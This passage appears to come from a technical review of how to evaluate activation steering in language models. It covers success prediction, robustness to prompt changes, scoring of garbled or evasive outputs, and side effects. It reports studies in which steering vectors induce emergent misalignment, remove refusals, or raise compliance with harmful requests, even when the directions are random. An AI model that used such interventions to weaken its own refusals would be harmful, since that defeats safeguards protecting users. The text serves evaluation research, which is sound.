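Even a perfect forecast of this kind would predict only the size of the effect for a whole concept. It could not identify the 30 inputs in the opening example for which the effect went in the wrong direction. The paper also validated the measure mainly on single-token answers, so its use for traits such as formality is still largely untested.

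### Forecasting from the first few tokens

Fan and colleagues tried to predict the outcome of each steering attempt separately. Their dataset, ASTEER, contains about 1.4 million steered answers, covering 150 concepts, 50 prompts, three models with up to 3 billion parameters, and two ways of making the steering vector, one tested at 45 strengths and the other at 18. A language model labelled each answer as under-steered (the concept is missing), successful (the concept is present and the answer is coherent) or over-steered (the answer no longer addresses the prompt). Three people checked 600 of the labels, and their agreement with the language model was 0.83 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

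Between 11% and 23% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model and method. These rates include every intervention strength tested, many of them far too weak or too strong, so a well-chosen strength would do better. As strength increased, the success rate rose and then fell. The range of strengths that worked was wide for some concepts and very narrow for others. It also varied between prompts, but less.

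Their predictor, SteerBoost, works in four steps:

1. Steer the model and let it write its first few tokens, up to six.
2. Run the same tokens through the model without the vector.
3. Compare the two sets of activations at several layers, measuring how far they differ and how closely the difference follows the steering vector.
4. Give these measurements, along with the strength and the length of the vector, to a set of decision trees that outputs one of the three labels.

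Fan and colleagues measured accuracy with macro-F1. For each label, F1 combines the share of cases with that label that the predictor identified and the share of its predictions of that label that were correct. Macro-F1 averages this over the three labels. For vectors made by averaging differences, SteerBoost scored about 0.80 on concepts it was trained on and 0.69 to 0.72 on 30 concepts left out of its training. For the other kind of vector, it scored 0.65 to 0.69 on the left-out concepts.

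The activations account for only part of this performance. When Fan and colleagues gave the trees only the strength and the vector's length, they scored 0.68 to 0.78 on familiar concepts, almost as good as the full predictor on Llama-3.2-3B. On unseen concepts, the trees without activations scored only 0.52 to 0.64, so the activations carry information that transfers.

SteerBoost correctly labelled 87% to 93% of over-steered answers, but it mislabelled 20% to 37% of successful ones as under-steered. An operator who trusted that label would increase the strength of a vector that was already working and might over-steer the model. Wrongly predicting success is worse if nobody checks the answer. Suppose, with invented but plausible numbers, that 200 of 1,000 attempts would succeed, and that the predictor approves 65% of these and 15% of the 800 failures. It then approves 130 good answers and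 120 bad ones, so almost half of the answers it approves are failures.

Fan and colleagues use the predictor more cautiously, to decide which strengths to try first. For each prompt, they rank the strengths by predicted chance of success, generate full answers in that order and stop when the judge accepts one. With up to 20 tries, this found a working strength about 98% as often as trying every strength, while generating about 11% as many tokens. A wrong prediction only wastes some computing time, because the judge still reads the answer. But the search chooses a strength separately for each prompt after seeing the results, so it doesn't make the effect of a fixed strength more predictable.

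ASTEER also doesn't measure how often inputs are anti-steerable in free text, because its "under-steered" label covers both answers that the vector left unchanged and answers that it pushed the wrong way. Tan and colleagues found that almost half the inputs can be anti-steerable, but that finding comes from two-option questions.

### The same strength on a changed prompt

A vector that works on held-out questions may still fail when the text around them changes. Tan and colleagues built vectors from plain prompts and then added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Steering generally still worked well on the datasets where it had worked well before, with rank correlations of 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen, but the effect was weaker on average, particularly for Qwen. Vectors also tended to transfer less well the more the added instruction changed the model's unsteered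 behaviour, although this relationship was weak (correlations of −0.26 and −0.46). Tan and colleagues see this as a problem because people often want steering to make a model do something it normally doesn't.

Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, made the test stricter by forbidding any adjustment. They chose one strength for each method and model on separate calibration data, then kept it for everything that followed. They covered eight behaviours with two-option questions and put each method through three tests, or gates:

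- Control: the mean probability of the target answer must reach 0.70 and rise by at least 0.15, accuracy must rise by at least 0.05, and the effect must not vary too much between inputs.
- Usefulness: accuracy on general benchmarks must fall by no more than 0.02.
- Robustness: when the prompt changes, the probability of the target answer must stay at 80% or more of its earlier value, even under the worst change.

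The changes included giving the model a role, relabelling the options from A and B to 1 and 2, translating the question into Chinese, and encoding it in Base64, which turns text into an unreadable string of letters and digits. For refusal, Ding and colleagues used four models to compare contrastive activation addition (CAA) with inference-time intervention (ITI), which takes its vector from a trained classifier. All eight combinations of method and model failed the control gate, and only one passed the robustness gate. The table shows the mean probability of the target answer, and the last column shows the Base64 figure divided by the steered one.

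| Model and method | Unsteered | Steered | Steered, Base64 | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, CAA | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, ITI | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat, CAA | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat, ITI | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CAA | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ITI | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
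| Gemma-7B, CAA | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-7B, ITI | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.72 |

All eight combinations failed the control gate, but steering raised the probability of the target answer in every row, so the failures mean only that the results fell short of a threshold. Ding and colleagues set the thresholds after inspecting development results, and other reasonable choices would let some combinations pass.

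The robustness result depends almost entirely on Base64, which produced the worst score in all eight rows. Every Base64 score is close to 0.5, the score expected from guessing between two options. These small models probably could not read the encoded question, and if so, their Base64 scores are weak evidence about steering. A model that guesses on Base64 also can't pass both gates, because a method must score at least 0.70 to pass the control gate and then keep at least 0.56 to pass the robustness gate. Gemma-7B with CAA passed the robustness gate because its steered score was only 0.58 to begin with, so falling to chance was a small drop.

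The milder prompt changes are more informative. When the prompt gave Llama-2-7B-Chat a role, the score for avoiding hallucination fell from 0.78 to 0.67 with CAA and from 0.83 to 0.68 with ITI. For refusal on Llama-2-13B-Chat, a role prompt raised both methods' scores from 0.75, one to 0.86 and the other to 0.88. The prompt alone may have caused some of these changes. The robustness score can't separate the prompt's effect from the vector's because it compares steered answers only with other steered answers. A tester has to run the unsteered model on the changed prompts too to find out what the vector contributes.

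### When the specification gets finer

Another test of transfer is to change how precisely the target is specified. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SteerEval, a benchmark with three levels of detail for each kind of goal. Level 1 is what to express, such as autonomy. Level 2 is how to express it, for instance by presenting decisions as the speaker's own choice. Level 3 is an exact piece of wording that anyone can check, such as the word "self-authored". SteerEval has eight concepts at each level in each of three domains (personality, sentiment and language features), or 72 in total, with 30 test questions for each concept.

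A language model scored every answer from 0 to 4 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. Xu and colleagues combined these with a harmonic mean, which stays low if any one of the scores is low. They compared three ways of making a vector: the main direction of variation (PCA), the difference of means, and RePS, which trains the vector directly. On Gemma-2-9B, the scores at level 1 were 1.67, 2.76 and 2.94 respectively. At level 3 they were 0.05, 0.07 and 1.72. (Averaging the three domains in the paper's main table gives slightly higher figures and the same pattern.)

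At level 3, the first two methods scored about as badly as the unsteered model, so they had almost no effect. The model could do the task, since prompting scored around 3.0 at every level. The decline isn't always steady. RePS did better on personality at level 2 than at level 1, and the large drop came only when the target was exact wording.

ASTEER shows a similar weakness with different concepts. Steering for surface features, such as emojis or a fixed number of bullet points, succeeded 7% to 15% of the time, compared with 13% to 30% for features such as tone or the use of analogies. So even if a vector controls "enthusiasm", it may not be able to produce a particular enthusiastic phrase. Some of the failure at level 3 may come from the choice of layer, because *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* found that steering a model towards a specific word worked only in its later layers.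 The choice of strength may also contribute, because Xu and colleagues selected it on the benchmark's validation data, which has only five questions per concept.

### What to report as evidence of predictability

The company from the earlier example, which wants to control formality, should divide its customer questions into three sets: one for building the vector, one for choosing the layer and strength, and one held back for the final test. If the engineers choose the strength that does best on the test questions, the test will overstate how well the vector works for customers. They should write down their chosen strength before the test, and also test a few nearby strengths to show how much the effect depends on strength.

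The report should give the mean shift, the spread of the shifts, the anti-steerable share and the number of inputs, because small tests can easily miss failures. If steering shifts the output the wrong way on none of 30 questions, the true share could still be as high as 9.5% (at 95% confidence), compared with about 3% for 100 questions. The report should also give these figures separately for groups that might behave differently, such as short questions, questions in slang or questions with a changed system prompt. Each group should be compared with the unsteered model on the same inputs.

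Unlike multiple-choice scores, free-text answers can vary by chance. If the model samples its tokens at random, two unsteered answers to the same question will differ in formality, and the second will be less formal about half the time. So one steered answer scoring lower than one unsteered answer doesn't prove that the question is anti-steerable. The engineers should generate several answers with and without the vector and compare the averages for each question.

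A useful report might read, with invented numbers: "We used separate questions to choose an intervention strength of 1.2. On 500 held-out questions, the intervention raised formality by 0.21 on average, and 90% of the shifts were between −0.04 and +0.43. It made the answers less formal on 7% of the questions (95% interval: 5% to 10%) and on 19% of the questions written in slang."

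## Scoring outputs when the intervention damages the model or the answer is evasive

A formality scorer gives a score to any text, even one that repeats the word "pursuant" forty times. If the engineers' steering vector produces text like that, the average shift in formality can look excellent. The engineers have to check that each output still answers the customer's question before they average the scores.

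Damage to the model and evasive answers can both distort the average score. The intervention may make the text incoherent or remove some of the model's abilities, including abilities on unrelated tasks, which need separate tests. An evasive output, such as a refusal, a hedge, a change of subject or an empty reply, neither shows the target behaviour nor answers normally.

### Five classes of output

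Suppose the engineers add the formality vector and a customer asks, "Can I still return the shoes I bought last week?" The model's answer can fall into one of five classes.

| Class | Possible answer | How to detect it | Easy to mistake for |
|---|---|---|---|
| On target | "You may return the shoes within thirty days of purchase." | A judge finds both the behaviour and an answer | Off-topic or evasive text in the right style |
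| Unchanged | "Sure, you've got thirty days!" | A judge finds an answer without the behaviour | A weak success |
| Incoherent | "Pursuant the hereby shoes pursuant hereby hereby" | Automatic checks for length, repetition and improbable text, then a judge | An unusual style that the target calls for |
| Off topic | "The manufacture of footwear has a long and distinguished history." | A judge reads the answer beside the question | An evasive change of subject |
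| Evasive | "We regret that we cannot comment on individual purchases." | A judge checks whether the customer got an answer | Lost ability, or a success if the target is caution |

A scorer that checks only vocabulary could rate four of these answers as formal, even though only one of them would help the customer.

Some outputs fit more than one description, so the judge should ask the same questions in the same order and stop at the first "no":

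1. Is the text readable? If not, it is incoherent.
2. Does it respond to this question? If not, it is off topic.
3. Does it answer the question? If not, it is evasive.
4. Does it show the target behaviour? If not, it is unchanged. If it does, it is on target.

The tester has to adapt step 3 when the target is a kind of refusal. If the aim is to make a model turn down dangerous requests, a clear refusal is on target. The tester also has to label the unsteered answers in the same way, because some will already be on target. The "unchanged" class includes answers that the vector pushed the wrong way, so the tester still has to measure the shift on each input in addition to the five counts.

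Automatic checks for incoherence are easy to run but miss some incoherent outputs. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) amplified sparse-autoencoder features linked to refusal in several small models. They flagged an output if it had fewer than five tokens, repeated one token more than 15 times in a row, or had a perplexity above e⁵ (about 148) under the unsteered model. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, and this limit corresponds to a typical probability of 0.7% per token.

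A valid short refusal such as "No." would fail the length check. A looped phrase such as "we regret to inform you we regret to inform you" would probably pass all three checks, because no token appears twice in a row and loops are easy to predict. Fluent text on the wrong subject would pass too. The perplexity check can also discard successes if the target is something the unsteered model would hardly ever write, such as a reply made only of emojis.

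Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, ran into most of these failures while trying to make a chat character more guarded. They first tried four published recipes for steering the small model Qwen3.5-4B by changing one neuron. The "Partner" recipe added words such as "partner" without changing how the character treated people, and "Sleepy" added mentions of sleep. With "Second Guesser", the model echoed the user's message or dropped its role, and with "Secret obsession" it produced repetitive, incoherent text. A keyword count could have scored the first two recipes as successes.

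Their own coherence rating puts broken, nonsensical and off-topic replies together at the bottom of a five-point scale. Ratings of the character's replies fell from about 4.9 without steering to between 4.2 and 4.6 with it, but these scores don't show whether the text became slightly garbled or drifted off the subject. The "over-steered" label in the ASTEER dataset has the same weakness. Garbled text suggests the steering strength is too high, while fluent text on the wrong subject may mean that the vector encodes a subject as well as the behaviour, in which case the engineers need better training examples.

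### When avoiding the question looks like success

Chawla and Dhiman then found their own neuron by comparing activations on eight pairs of guarded and eager replies. When they raised it at a strength of 0.3, one of their three language-model judges rated the replies 2.92 for interpersonal distance on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.17 without steering. Raising each of three randomly chosen neurons in the same layer gave ratings of 1.50 to 1.83.

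One of the nine test messages asked for 9 times 6. The unsteered model answered correctly in all three trials, and with random neurons steered it answered correctly in eight of nine. With the chosen neuron at 0.3, the model answered correctly in one of three trials, and at 0.4 in two of three. Every number it gave was right. In the other trials it avoided the question with replies such as "Who cares about math".

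These replies look more like avoidance than inability, though three trials per strength are very few. Task quality hardly changed on six ordinary tasks without the character prompt (4.06 out of 5 unsteered, 3.97 at a strength of 0.3), which fits that reading. An accuracy test would mark the replies wrong, and a reader might conclude that steering had damaged the model's arithmetic.

Evasion is hard to score here because the intervention is meant to make the model guarded. A noncommittal reply is a success when the message is an invitation but a failure when it is an arithmetic question, and the average distance rating includes both kinds of message. If the two evasive arithmetic replies at strength 0.3 each went from 1 to 5 on the distance scale, they would add 8/27, or about 0.3 points, to the average of the 27 replies at that strength. The average rose by 1.75 points, so most of the rise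 must come from other replies.

Refusals are hard to count even when they are the behavior being tested. Khan and colleagues used a keyword classifier that found only 57.5% of refusals and tended to miss soft ones, which turn down a request without saying so plainly. If it missed the same share at every steering strength and raised no false alarms, a true rise of 17.4 percentage points would be measured as a rise of 10. They point out that the missed refusals make their features look harder to steer than they are.

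The same classifier would overstate the success of an intervention meant to remove refusals. Suppose a vector changes "I can't help with that" to "There are many perspectives on this topic". The keyword count falls, so the intervention appears to work, but the user still has no answer.

### One set of outputs, four success rates

Suppose the engineers label 100 steered outputs and find 36 on target, 24 unchanged, 20 incoherent, 12 off topic and 8 evasive. The success rate is 36% if they count all the outputs, 45% (36/80) if they drop the incoherent ones, and 60% (36/60) if they keep only the on-target and unchanged ones.

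The score can be even higher if the aim is to suppress a behaviour, such as flattery. An on-target output is now a normal answer without flattery, and an unchanged output still flatters. If the engineers count every output without flattery as a success, the same 100 outputs score 76%, but 40 of those 76 outputs are garbled, off-topic or evasive.

The choice of score can also reverse a comparison. Suppose a weaker strength of the same vector gives 45 outputs on target, 50 unchanged, 2 incoherent, 2 off topic and 1 evasive:

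| Score | Stronger | Weaker |
|---|---|---|
| On target, out of all outputs | 36% | 45% |
| On target, after dropping incoherent outputs | 45% | 46% |
| On target, out of on-target and unchanged outputs | 60% | 47% |
| Behaviour absent, out of all outputs | 76% | 50% |

The weaker strength gives more customers what the company wants. But engineers who discard the failures, or who count absence as success, would choose the stronger one because the extra damage raises its score.

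The 60% figure measures how often the model shows the behaviour when it gives a normal answer, which may matter to a researcher who studies how the model represents formality. The company's customers receive all 100 outputs, so the company needs the 36% figure.

### Overdrive

Overdrive means using a strength so high that damage replaces the intended effect. Some simple geometry suggests why it happens. Suppose the added vector αv is at right angles to the original activation h and is r times as long. The cosine similarity between the new activation and v is then

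r / √(1 + r²)

That gives 0.29 when r is 0.3, 0.71 when r is 1, and 0.95 when r is 3. In the last case the new activation points almost entirely along v. Many models rescale each activation to a standard length before a layer uses it, so the part that carries the customer's question shrinks as the added part grows. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (Liu, 2026) uses the same kind of quantity, the alignment between the activation and the direction a neuron writes in, to study when pushing one neuron controls a behaviour and when it makes the output collapse.

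How hard a vector can be pushed before the output collapses depends on the vector and the direction of the push. In the experiment with the guarded character, r was 0.3 at a strength of 0.3, because Chawla and Dhiman scaled each push to the typical length of an activation. The replies generally became more distant up to a strength of 0.4. At 0.5, the distance ratings stopped rising and coherence dropped, so the character became vaguer instead of colder. In the opposite direction, the same neuron still gave coherent text at −0.5, but a random neuron at that strength made the output collapse. A strength that is safe for one neuron may therefore not be safe for another.

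Where the intervention enters the network may also matter. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, call the loss of coherence a major obstacle to practical use. They suspect that it comes from editing the main activation, which mixes information about everything the model is processing, so steering also amplifies unrelated noise. They propose instead to steer only three attention heads, which are parts of a layer that move information between tokens. If they are right, engineers could get the same effect with less damage by intervening in a narrower place.

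Overdrive is most misleading when a low score is the desired result. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, studied an effect in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples becomes harmful on unrelated subjects too. They trained a copy of Qwen3.5-27B, a larger open-weight model, to write insecure code. They recorded the activations of the original and the copy on 6,000 programming requests, averaged the difference, and added the resulting vector to the original model. The original almost never gave harmful answers to two standard sets of harmful requests. With the vector added, it gave harmful answers more often than the trained copy did.

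The score is the share of all prompts for which a judge rated the answer harmful and gave it more than 50 for coherence. As the intervention strength increased, the score rose and then fell, and at the higher strengths the text degenerated. A garbled answer lowers this score as much as a refusal does, since neither is both harmful and coherent, so the fall alone doesn't show that the model started refusing again.

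Suppose that at a moderate intervention strength, 60 of 100 answers are harmful and readable, 35 are refusals and 5 are garbled. Suppose also that at a higher strength, 20 are harmful and readable, 5 are refusals and 75 are garbled. The score falls from 60% to 20%, but refusals also fall, and the harmful share of readable answers rises from 63% to 80%. The score alone can't show whether the model became safer, so refusals need to be counted separately.

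### Three rules for damaged outputs

Researchers deal with damage in different ways, and each way can bias the result.

One option is to limit the damage before measuring the effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) steered GPT-4o with sparse-autoencoder features, setting each feature to the highest strength that kept incoherent answers at or below 10%. They narrowed 1,000 candidate features to the ten with the most control over misalignment, including one for a "toxic persona". Strengthening these features made the original model misaligned, and weakening them suppressed misalignment in models that had acquired it through training.

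This rule would reject the stronger setting in the worked example, where 20% of outputs were incoherent. It also limits how much excluding incoherent answers can inflate the measured rate. With at most 10% incoherent, a true rate of 50% can rise only to 50/90, or 56%. The study's default misalignment score replaces incoherent answers with fresh samples, which has much the same effect as excluding them.

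But a limit on incoherent answers doesn't rule out evasive ones. An intervention that makes the model dodge 30% of questions in clear prose could pass, and when the aim is to suppress misalignment, those dodges would count as successes. The results also depend on how the grader defines incoherence. Wang and colleagues counted satirical and absurd answers as incoherent, and models trained on obviously bad advice gave more of them. If some of the absurd answers were also harmful, this rule may understate how often those models gave harmful advice.

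A small test can also pass an intervention that does too much damage. The study used 44 prompts to measure misalignment. If a tester drew only one answer per prompt, a strength that made 15% of outputs incoherent would still pass a 10% limit about 19% of the time. The tester should therefore use held-out prompts to check both the incoherence and the effect at the chosen strength.

Another option is to remove the damaged outputs and score the rest, as Khan and colleagues did. At one layer, their filter removed about 24% of the outputs. They were looking for the lowest strength at which a feature raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points, so it matters whether the filter alone could produce such a rise.

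Removing garbled answers before scoring can raise the refusal rate even when the intervention causes no new refusals. Suppose that 32 of 100 answers are refusals before steering, and that the intervention garbles 24 of the other 68 and changes nothing else. The refusal rate among the remaining answers is 32/76, or 42%, which passes the threshold. If the intervention had garbled 24 of the refusals instead, the rate would have dropped. The bias can go either way because each steering strength leaves a different set of prompts to score. To check for it, a tester can compare steered and unsteered answers on the same remaining prompts, and publish the share removed at every strength. Khan and colleagues also excluded an entire layer of one model from their main analysis because its outputs had collapsed, which is safer than scoring the few usable ones.

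The remaining option is to keep every output, as Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) did in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*. They steered the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3.1 towards or away from social events, which are story events that change the relations between characters. They generated 100 stories for each condition at each of six strengths and measured the share of each story's events that were social. They kept short, truncated and degenerate stories, and scored stories with no events as zero.

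Under this rule, every ruined story lowers the average share of social events. That makes the test strict when the aim is to raise the share, but when the aim is to lower it, damage counts as success. Suppose social events make up 26% of an average story, and the intervention ruins 20 of 100 stories so badly that they contain no events. The average falls to 20.8%, even if the share in the other 80 stories stays the same.

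The share moved in both intended directions only at the two highest strengths, and the higher strengths somewhat reduced quality. The upward shift is therefore more convincing. Jung and colleagues also added a random direction at each strength, which helps check whether damage caused the downward shift. Damage would be the likely explanation if a random direction of the same size lowered the share by as much.

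In the worked example with 100 outputs, 45% are on target if the incoherent ones are removed and 36% if every output is kept. If the aim is suppression and the score is "behaviour absent", the figures are 70% and 76%. Keeping every output is therefore cautious when the intervention is meant to add a behaviour, but it inflates the score when the intervention is meant to remove one. The company can avoid this by counting a suppression as successful only if the behaviour is absent and the customer still gets an answer, which brings the score back to 36%.

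### Random pushes and human checks

Random controls need the same five labels as the intervention, because an arbitrary push can also produce striking text. An online catalogue from 2026 records a model's replies to "Who are you?" as each of its 442,368 neurons was pushed up and then down. Of the 884,736 replies, it lists 34,220 (3.9%) as coming from someone or something other than an AI, and 35,074 (4.0%) as off topic. One reply to one question per push isn't enough to show that any of the neurons controls the model's identity, and the counts are only as accurate as the labelling. Anyone who tries hundreds of thousands of interventions and looks only at the best replies will find impressive ones, so a neuron chosen this way has to work again on new prompts.

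People also need to check some of the labels. In the study of the guarded character, two of the language-model judges gave identical distance scores to 256 of 324 outputs, but models can agree because they make the same mistakes. In a blind comparison of single replies, the human reviewer found the steered reply more distant when they noticed a difference, but called many pairs about the same.

Wang and colleagues read a sample of high-scoring answers from every model they called misaligned and confirmed that most of those answers were misaligned. This check catches false alarms but not harmful answers that the grader missed. To find those, a tester should also read a random sample of the outputs labelled unchanged, incoherent, off topic or evasive, including any that an automatic filter removed, and correct the counts if the labels are often wrong.

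## Measuring side effects and comparing the intervention with simpler ones

The five labels describe how the formality vector changes answers to customers' questions. But the vector is also applied when the model calculates a refund, refuses a dangerous request or corrects a customer's mistake, and it may change how well the model does those things.

To call the vector's effect bounded, the engineers need a list of behaviours that must not change, a measure for each, a limit on each that they set before the test, and results at the strength they plan to use. If they demonstrate formality at a strength of 1.2 and harmlessness at 0.5, they have tested two different interventions. The company's list might start like this, with invented limits:

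| Must not change | Measure | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Refund sums | Share correct on past cases | At most 2 points lower |
| Refusal of dangerous requests | Share refused | At most 1 point lower |
| Help with ordinary requests | Share answered | At most 1 point lower |
| Correcting a customer's mistake | Share corrected | At most 3 points lower |

The limits have to come first, because engineers who have just seen a four-point loss are likely to find four points acceptable.

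### Setting a limit and testing it on new questions

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) applied contrastive activation addition to four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The study steered each of seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, up and down, giving 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction. To protect general knowledge, school science and common sense, it measured each with a standard multiple-choice benchmark and limited the loss of accuracy to 1, 3 or 5 percentage points.

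For each strength α, Raj calculated the change in accuracy on every benchmark k, took the lower confidence bound Lₖ(α) of that change, and kept the worst of the three:

C(α) = min Lₖ(α)

A strength is allowed under a limit ε if C(α) ≥ −ε. From the allowed strengths, Raj chose the one that shifted the target behaviour most, or zero if no other strength was both allowed and useful. Repeating this for each limit produces a trade-off curve showing the largest shift available for a given loss of ability. Raj then froze the layer and strength and tested them on new questions. A setting passed if the behaviour still shifted the right way and scores on all three benchmarks stayed within the limit.

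| Limit on lost accuracy | Combinations with a usable strength | Survived on new questions | Survivors among usable | Survivors among all 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

Raj reports the share of usable settings that survived. The strict limit does much worse in the last column, which is the relevant one for engineers who haven't yet found a usable strength.

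Most failures at the 1-point limit were due to accuracy. Of the 24 settings, 23 still shifted the behaviour, but only 9 kept their accuracy within the limit. Across all the settings, the probability of the target answer moved in the intended direction by an average of 0.125 when Raj chose the strengths and 0.124 on the new questions.

Some of the accuracy failures come from selection, since a setting may pass the first test partly by luck, and others come from noise. For example, an edit might correct 60 of 1,500 answers and make 60 others wrong. Overall accuracy is unchanged, but the lower confidence bound on the change is more than a point below zero, so the edit fails the 1-point limit. Raj acknowledges that the low survival at this limit may partly reflect this uncertainty. With 6,000 questions and the same rate of changes, the edit would pass.

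Staying within the limits also didn't show that other abilities were preserved. Raj tested the settings chosen under the 3-point limit on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. Accuracy fell by 10.24 points on average, though this figure is rough because the test had only 64 questions and only 14 of the 56 conditions showed a statistically clear fall. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.63% on average, with larger rises when the push was larger relative to the activation. A company that limited losses only on Raj's three benchmarks could truthfully report a loss of no more than 3 points on them even if its model had become worse at calculating refunds.

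On two-option questions, the vectors could usually both increase and decrease each behaviour, but when the models wrote full answers, this was true only for sycophancy. Steering towards more refusal slightly lowered it, from 2.62 to 2.51 on a scale from 0 to 4, and steering hallucination in either direction raised it from 1.86 to about 2.08.

### How widely side effects spread

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, used a much longer list: 18 datasets covering refusal, bias, hallucination, social behaviours such as flattery, reasoning, honesty, and moral and political judgement. They steered three small models with five methods, either to remove refusals or to reduce bias or hallucination, and then scored the behaviours they had not targeted. They combine the unintended changes in one number, called entanglement:

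E = √( (1/n) Σ (y′_d − y_d)² )

Here y_d is the unsteered score on dataset d, y′_d is the steered score, and n is the number of datasets outside the target. Squaring the changes means that a rise counts as much as a fall, which suits a claim that nothing else changed. But E can hide a large drop on one dataset. It is 0.10 if 15 of 16 datasets stay the same and one falls by 40 points, and it is also 0.10 if all 16 move by 10 points. A company therefore needs a separate limit for each behaviour it cares about.

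Reasoning barely changed, with entanglement below 2% in every case, so testing reasoning alone would have missed the larger side effects. Social behaviours were the most fragile, with losses of up to 76%. Removing refusals lowered performance on commonsense morality by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination shifted the models' political views, by as much as 28% to the left in one case and 25% to the right in another.

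The reasoning result seems to conflict with the drop in school maths performance that Raj found. The two main reasoning tests in *SteeringSafety* are multiple-choice, while GSM8K problems take several written steps, and one wrong step can make the answer wrong. That may explain the difference, though the studies also used different methods and intervention strengths.

When choosing interventions, Siu and colleagues discarded any combination of layer and strength that changed the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions by an average KL divergence of more than 0.1. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and zero means they are identical. With two possible tokens, moving from 50/50 to about 71/29 gives a divergence of roughly 0.1. Dropping this limit made steering against refusal and hallucination more effective, but often more than doubled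 the side effects. A model can still flatter its users more when its next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions barely change. Even with the limit, entanglement for social behaviours and for moral and political judgement exceeded 10% on Llama-3.1-8B.

They also tried applying the vector only when a prompt's activation resembled those of the prompts they wanted to affect. For refusal, this worked as well as steering without the KL limit, and its side effects were close to those of steering with the limit. It did worse for bias, because the prompts about bias were so similar to ordinary ones that the intervention often ran when it shouldn't have.

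The number of side effects a study finds depends on how many behaviours it checks. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steered summaries for topic, sentiment, toxicity and reading difficulty. They found that steering one generally did not change the others, but steering towards toxicity also made the sentiment more negative. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, scored 67 behaviours and found widespread side effects.

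Their test used three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They steered each behaviour at five strengths, generated four answers per strength to each of 96 prompts, and had a language model score every answer from 1 to 4 for all 67 behaviours. They then fitted a line to the scores to measure how each behaviour changed with strength. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a statistically significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points across the whole range of strengths that left the text intact. Steering over half that range should produce roughly half the change.

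Many vectors made the model either more elaborate or more terse, and this accounted for about 64% of the variation in the side effects. A formality vector could easily have this side effect too. Limiting answer length would address only part of the problem, since length explained at most 19% of the effects.

### Random directions and safety

A steering vector can weaken a model's safety behaviour even if it wasn't derived from anything related to safety. The revised version of *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov et al., 2025) reports that steering in random directions raised models' compliance rate on harmful requests from 0% to between 1% and 13%.

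By contrast, random directions in the study by Ong and colleagues moved the scores by only about 0.007 points on average. That average could still include a rise in harmful compliance at the low end of the range that Korznikov and colleagues found, though not one of 13%. One of the six sets of prompts in the Ong study consisted of borderline-harmful requests. If a random direction moved one in a hundred of those answers from the bottom of a scale to the top, a change of 3 points, the average over all the prompts would change by 3 × 1/100 × 1/6, or 0.005 points.

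The company should count harmful compliance separately, which requires many requests. If the vector raises the rate from 0% to 1%, a test with 100 harmful requests has a 37% chance of finding no failures, and a test with 300 has about a 5% chance.

### Forecasting side effects before steering

Measuring 67 behaviours took about 128,000 steered answers per model, so predicting side effects reliably would save a lot of work. A common shortcut is to check whether two steering vectors point in similar directions, assuming that similar vectors have similar effects. For example, if a new vector is nearly at right angles to the refusal vector, engineers might assume that it won't affect refusals.

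Ong and colleagues show why the similarity between two vectors doesn't reliably predict their side effects. A pair of vectors has one similarity score, but steering with each can affect the other's behaviour differently. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had opposite signs. Similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects, and similarity to the refusal vector had no positive correlation with the measured effect on refusal. Over 1,176 measurements, Raj found a correlation of 0.290 between similarity and the effect of one behaviour's vector on another behaviour. When the sign was ignored, the correlation with the size of the effect was only 0.042.

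The forecasting method that Ong and colleagues propose uses only unsteered text:

1. Generate between about 1,300 and 2,000 ordinary answers, and record the activations both at the layer where the vector will go in and at a layer four or five further on.
2. Fit a linear map W that predicts the later activation from the earlier one.
3. For each behaviour j, fit a probe rⱼ, which is the direction in the later activations that best predicts the judge's score for that behaviour.
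4. For a steering vector vᵢ, calculate the inner product ⟨Wvᵢ, rⱼ⟩. A positive result predicts that behaviour j will increase, and a negative one that it will decrease.

This avoids the symmetry problem because the vector and the probe serve different purposes. For the top tenth of predicted side effects, the forecast got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. These figures cover only the behaviours that the probes could detect reliably, which numbered 37 to 46 depending on the model.

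The method was less useful for predicting the size of side effects. Its scores are not calibrated, so a forecast of 0.3 doesn't mean a change of 0.3 points. How much each behaviour had moved under other vectors was a better guide to which side effects would be largest. Engineers can use the forecast to decide what to test first, but it doesn't show that a side effect will stay within a limit.

### Why a bound on a small edit may fail for a large one

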